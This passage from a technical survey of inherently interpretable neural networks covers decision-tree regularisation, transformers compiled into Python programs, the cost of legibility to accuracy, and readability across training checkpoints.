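Across the tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. The lowest figure was for predicting deaths in hospital, so a doctor who relied on that tree would wrongly predict the network's answer for nearly one patient in five. The tree also describes only which inputs lead to which answers. Its questions don't correspond to particular parts of the network, so nobody can confirm the explanation by changing the network. And a tree is readable only if its inputs mean something to people, as blood oxygen does but the individual pixels of a photograph don't.

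A single small tree rarely suits every case. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) used a separate tree for each of several predefined groups of inputs. They report that this produced simpler explanations than other penalties did, without a loss of accuracy.

### Transformers that convert into programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, limited what each part of a transformer can do. In their models, the residual stream is a list of named variables, such as the current token and its position. A typical attention head learns a rule that pairs each value of one variable with a value of another. It finds the nearest token that fits the rule and copies a variable from it. Other heads count the matches. Each MLP is a lookup table with two inputs, so if each input can take eight values,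 the table has 64 rows.

Gradient descent can't directly train a discrete choice, such as which variable to read, so training starts with a weighted mixture of all the options and gradually sharpens it until only one is left. A program then converts the finished model into Python code that gives the same answers.

On five of seven small tasks, such as reversing a string, the models were right more than 99% of the time. One model that sorts short lists became a program of about 300 lines, plus a table of weights that determines the answers. It sorts by rules of thumb. For example, one head checks whether the list contains a 1 and, if so, makes 1 a more likely answer for the first two positions. People can read every line of such a program without finding a sensible algorithm in it, because nothing in training favored one.

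Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, used a program's code to find the cause of an error that a random test had missed. The program labelled each number in a list with how often it occurred, and it was right on every example in the random test. But a search for errors found that it labelled seven 4s as occurring six times. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because no number occurred seven times in any training example. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs.

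Their program for ranking numbers by frequency was much harder to understand. It has 96 attention heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines of code. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position through the scores for each possible answer:

| Contribution to the score | For answering 3 | For answering 4 |
|---|---|---|
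| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

One mistake happened because the weights attached to a correct count were bad. Each part of the model is legible on its own, but Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full algorithm, since many parts combine to produce each answer.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) got shorter programs by letting variables hold any number and using an automated search for a formula that describes each MLP. For example, one model had learned *x* + *y* − 2*xy* to tell whether two binary digits *x* and *y* differ. The programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, but on one of the physics tasks the program was right only 2% of the time.

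Changing the limit could also control which algorithm the model learned. A model that outputs the larger of two numbers normally calculates it in an MLP. With the MLPs removed, the model learned to find the larger number with an attention head and copy it.

These newer models are still tiny. The deepest that Lee and colleagues trained have six layers, and neither team tested its models on ordinary language. Lee and colleagues also tried their own implementation of Adaptive Transformer Programs, a 2025 refinement of Friedman's method, on frequency ranking, where it lowered the average share of correct tokens from 82% to 65%.

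### Limiting modules and the traffic between them

The LessWrong post *Neural net / decision tree hybrids* proposes dividing a model into modules small enough for a person to audit, and limiting the information they exchange. Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into blocks, but their designers did this to reduce computation. The post suggests dividing the model further than is best for performance, and accepting slightly worse performance as an "interpretability tax".

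The post starts from an estimate that researchers can understand and rebuild a part with about 50,000 weights, and assumes this will rise to 500,000. A future model with 300 trillion weights would then need 600 million modules, which is too many to read. The post therefore suggests aiming for 500,000 modules of 500,000 weights each, or 250 billion in total. Other methods would have to make the model about a thousand times smaller.

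Even at an hour per module, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read all 500,000 modules. A large team could read them, but there are also about 125 billion possible pairs of modules, so the limit on traffic between modules matters at least as much as the limit on their size. If every module could send anything to every other, people could understand each module and still not know what the model would do.

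The post suggests testing understanding by rebuilding a module by hand, putting it into the model and checking whether performance recovers after a little more training. This is a good test, but the post is a research plan and reports no results for language models. The plan also depends on the hypothesis that a few simple concepts can describe the world well, so that modules could communicate in terms people understand. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons and other unrelated facts is a reason to doubt this hypothesis.

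### Whether legibility has to cost accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. On data with meaningful columns, such as ages and prior convictions, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In one of her examples, a list of three short rules predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. She reasoned that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them may be simple.

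Wu and colleagues made a similar observation about neural networks and hoped that training could find the simpler ones. Their results only partly support Rudin. Their networks became easier to imitate with little loss of accuracy, but decision trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than the networks. Rudin would also object to using a tree to explain a network when the two disagree in up to a fifth of cases.

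A limit can improve accuracy on new data. Friedman and colleagues trained small models on about 14,000 sentences to find the names of people, places and organisations. The program-like transformer scored 76.1 on a standard measure of accuracy, and an ordinary transformer scored 70.5. With so few examples, the limit may have kept the model from memorising details that don't generalise. But on the hardest versions of the algorithmic tasks, with longer inputs and more symbols, ordinary transformers scored more than 50 percentage points higher.

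Limits on complexity have generally made language models perform worse or require more width. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights raised the loss at a fixed model size. The Sparse Transformer had to be eight times as wide as the dense model to match it. Softmax linear units seemed to have almost no effect on performance, but they may have hidden features instead of clarifying them.

Rudin's argument and these measurements are compatible if the performance lost by limiting complexity depends on the task. Three rules can predict rearrest about as well as anything else because the available data contain little more that helps. A language model lowers its loss by learning millions of small facts and exceptions, so any limit on how much it can store or use is likely to raise its loss. Rudin's argument would apply to language if somebody found a simple model that predicts text as well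 as a large one, but nobody has found one.

To justify its drawbacks, a limit must also make a model much more legible than dense models already are with existing methods. Arora and colleagues found that a circuit on the order of 100 ordinary neurons could control a behaviour in a model trained without any such limit. The figure of 12 neurons per prompt doesn't show whether limited models are much more legible than that, because the tasks and tests were different.

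### Checkpoints of limited models

Complexity limits might make a model readable at every checkpoint, and the checkpoints might show why a circuit has the parts it does. But this works only if the limit already applies when the early checkpoints are saved. Gao and colleagues tighten their limit over at least the first half of training, and program-like transformers start with mixtures of choices that no simple program describes.

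Partway through training, one of Lee and colleagues' models for addition gave completely correct answers to 90.5% of problems. When they converted that checkpoint into a program, only 14.2% of the program's answers were right, because the model had been relying on mixtures that the conversion removed. By the end of training, when the choices were nearly sharp, the model's own accuracy had fallen to 56.1%. On another task, five models all passed 99.8% accuracy during training, but only one had a perfect score at the end.

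At each stage of training, Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of choices about which variable to read that already matched the final ones. They also measured how much worse the model became when they forced every choice to be sharp instead of a mixture. The model's ordinary loss fell first, then the choices settled, and only then could the model do without its mixtures. In models like these, early checkpoints show that the model has learned the task but not yet the program that a person will eventually read. Similarly, the mechanism in Nanda and colleagues' addition network became cleaner only after it had formed.

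Both teams followed accuracy and structure through training without tracing what individual features mean. The Sparse Transformer is better suited to tracing features because its limit of eight active neurons doesn't depend on gradual sharpening. Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 models with a checkpoint at every tenth of training so that others could study how features and circuits form, but their paper analyses only the finished models.

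A neuron keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next, so researchers could follow it without training a crosscoder. They would still have to check whether its meaning had changed, as the functions of some attention heads did in the public training runs. Every 1,000 steps, the training program also gave new random weights to any neurons that were almost never active, so neuron 3125 at one checkpoint might have nothing in common with neuron 3125 at the next. The first checkpoint comes after 30,000 steps, so the checkpoints don't capture anything that forms and disappears before then.

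The main model has 40,960 neurons. At five seconds per description, a person could read them all in about 57 hours, or in about 24 days for all ten checkpoints. If most neurons keep their meaning between checkpoints, the reader would need to study only those that change. The released checkpoints are enough to find out how many neurons keep their meaning. Researchers could write descriptions for the finished model, test them on each earlier checkpoint, and ablate the neurons whose descriptions still fit to see whether they already had the same effect as in the finished model.
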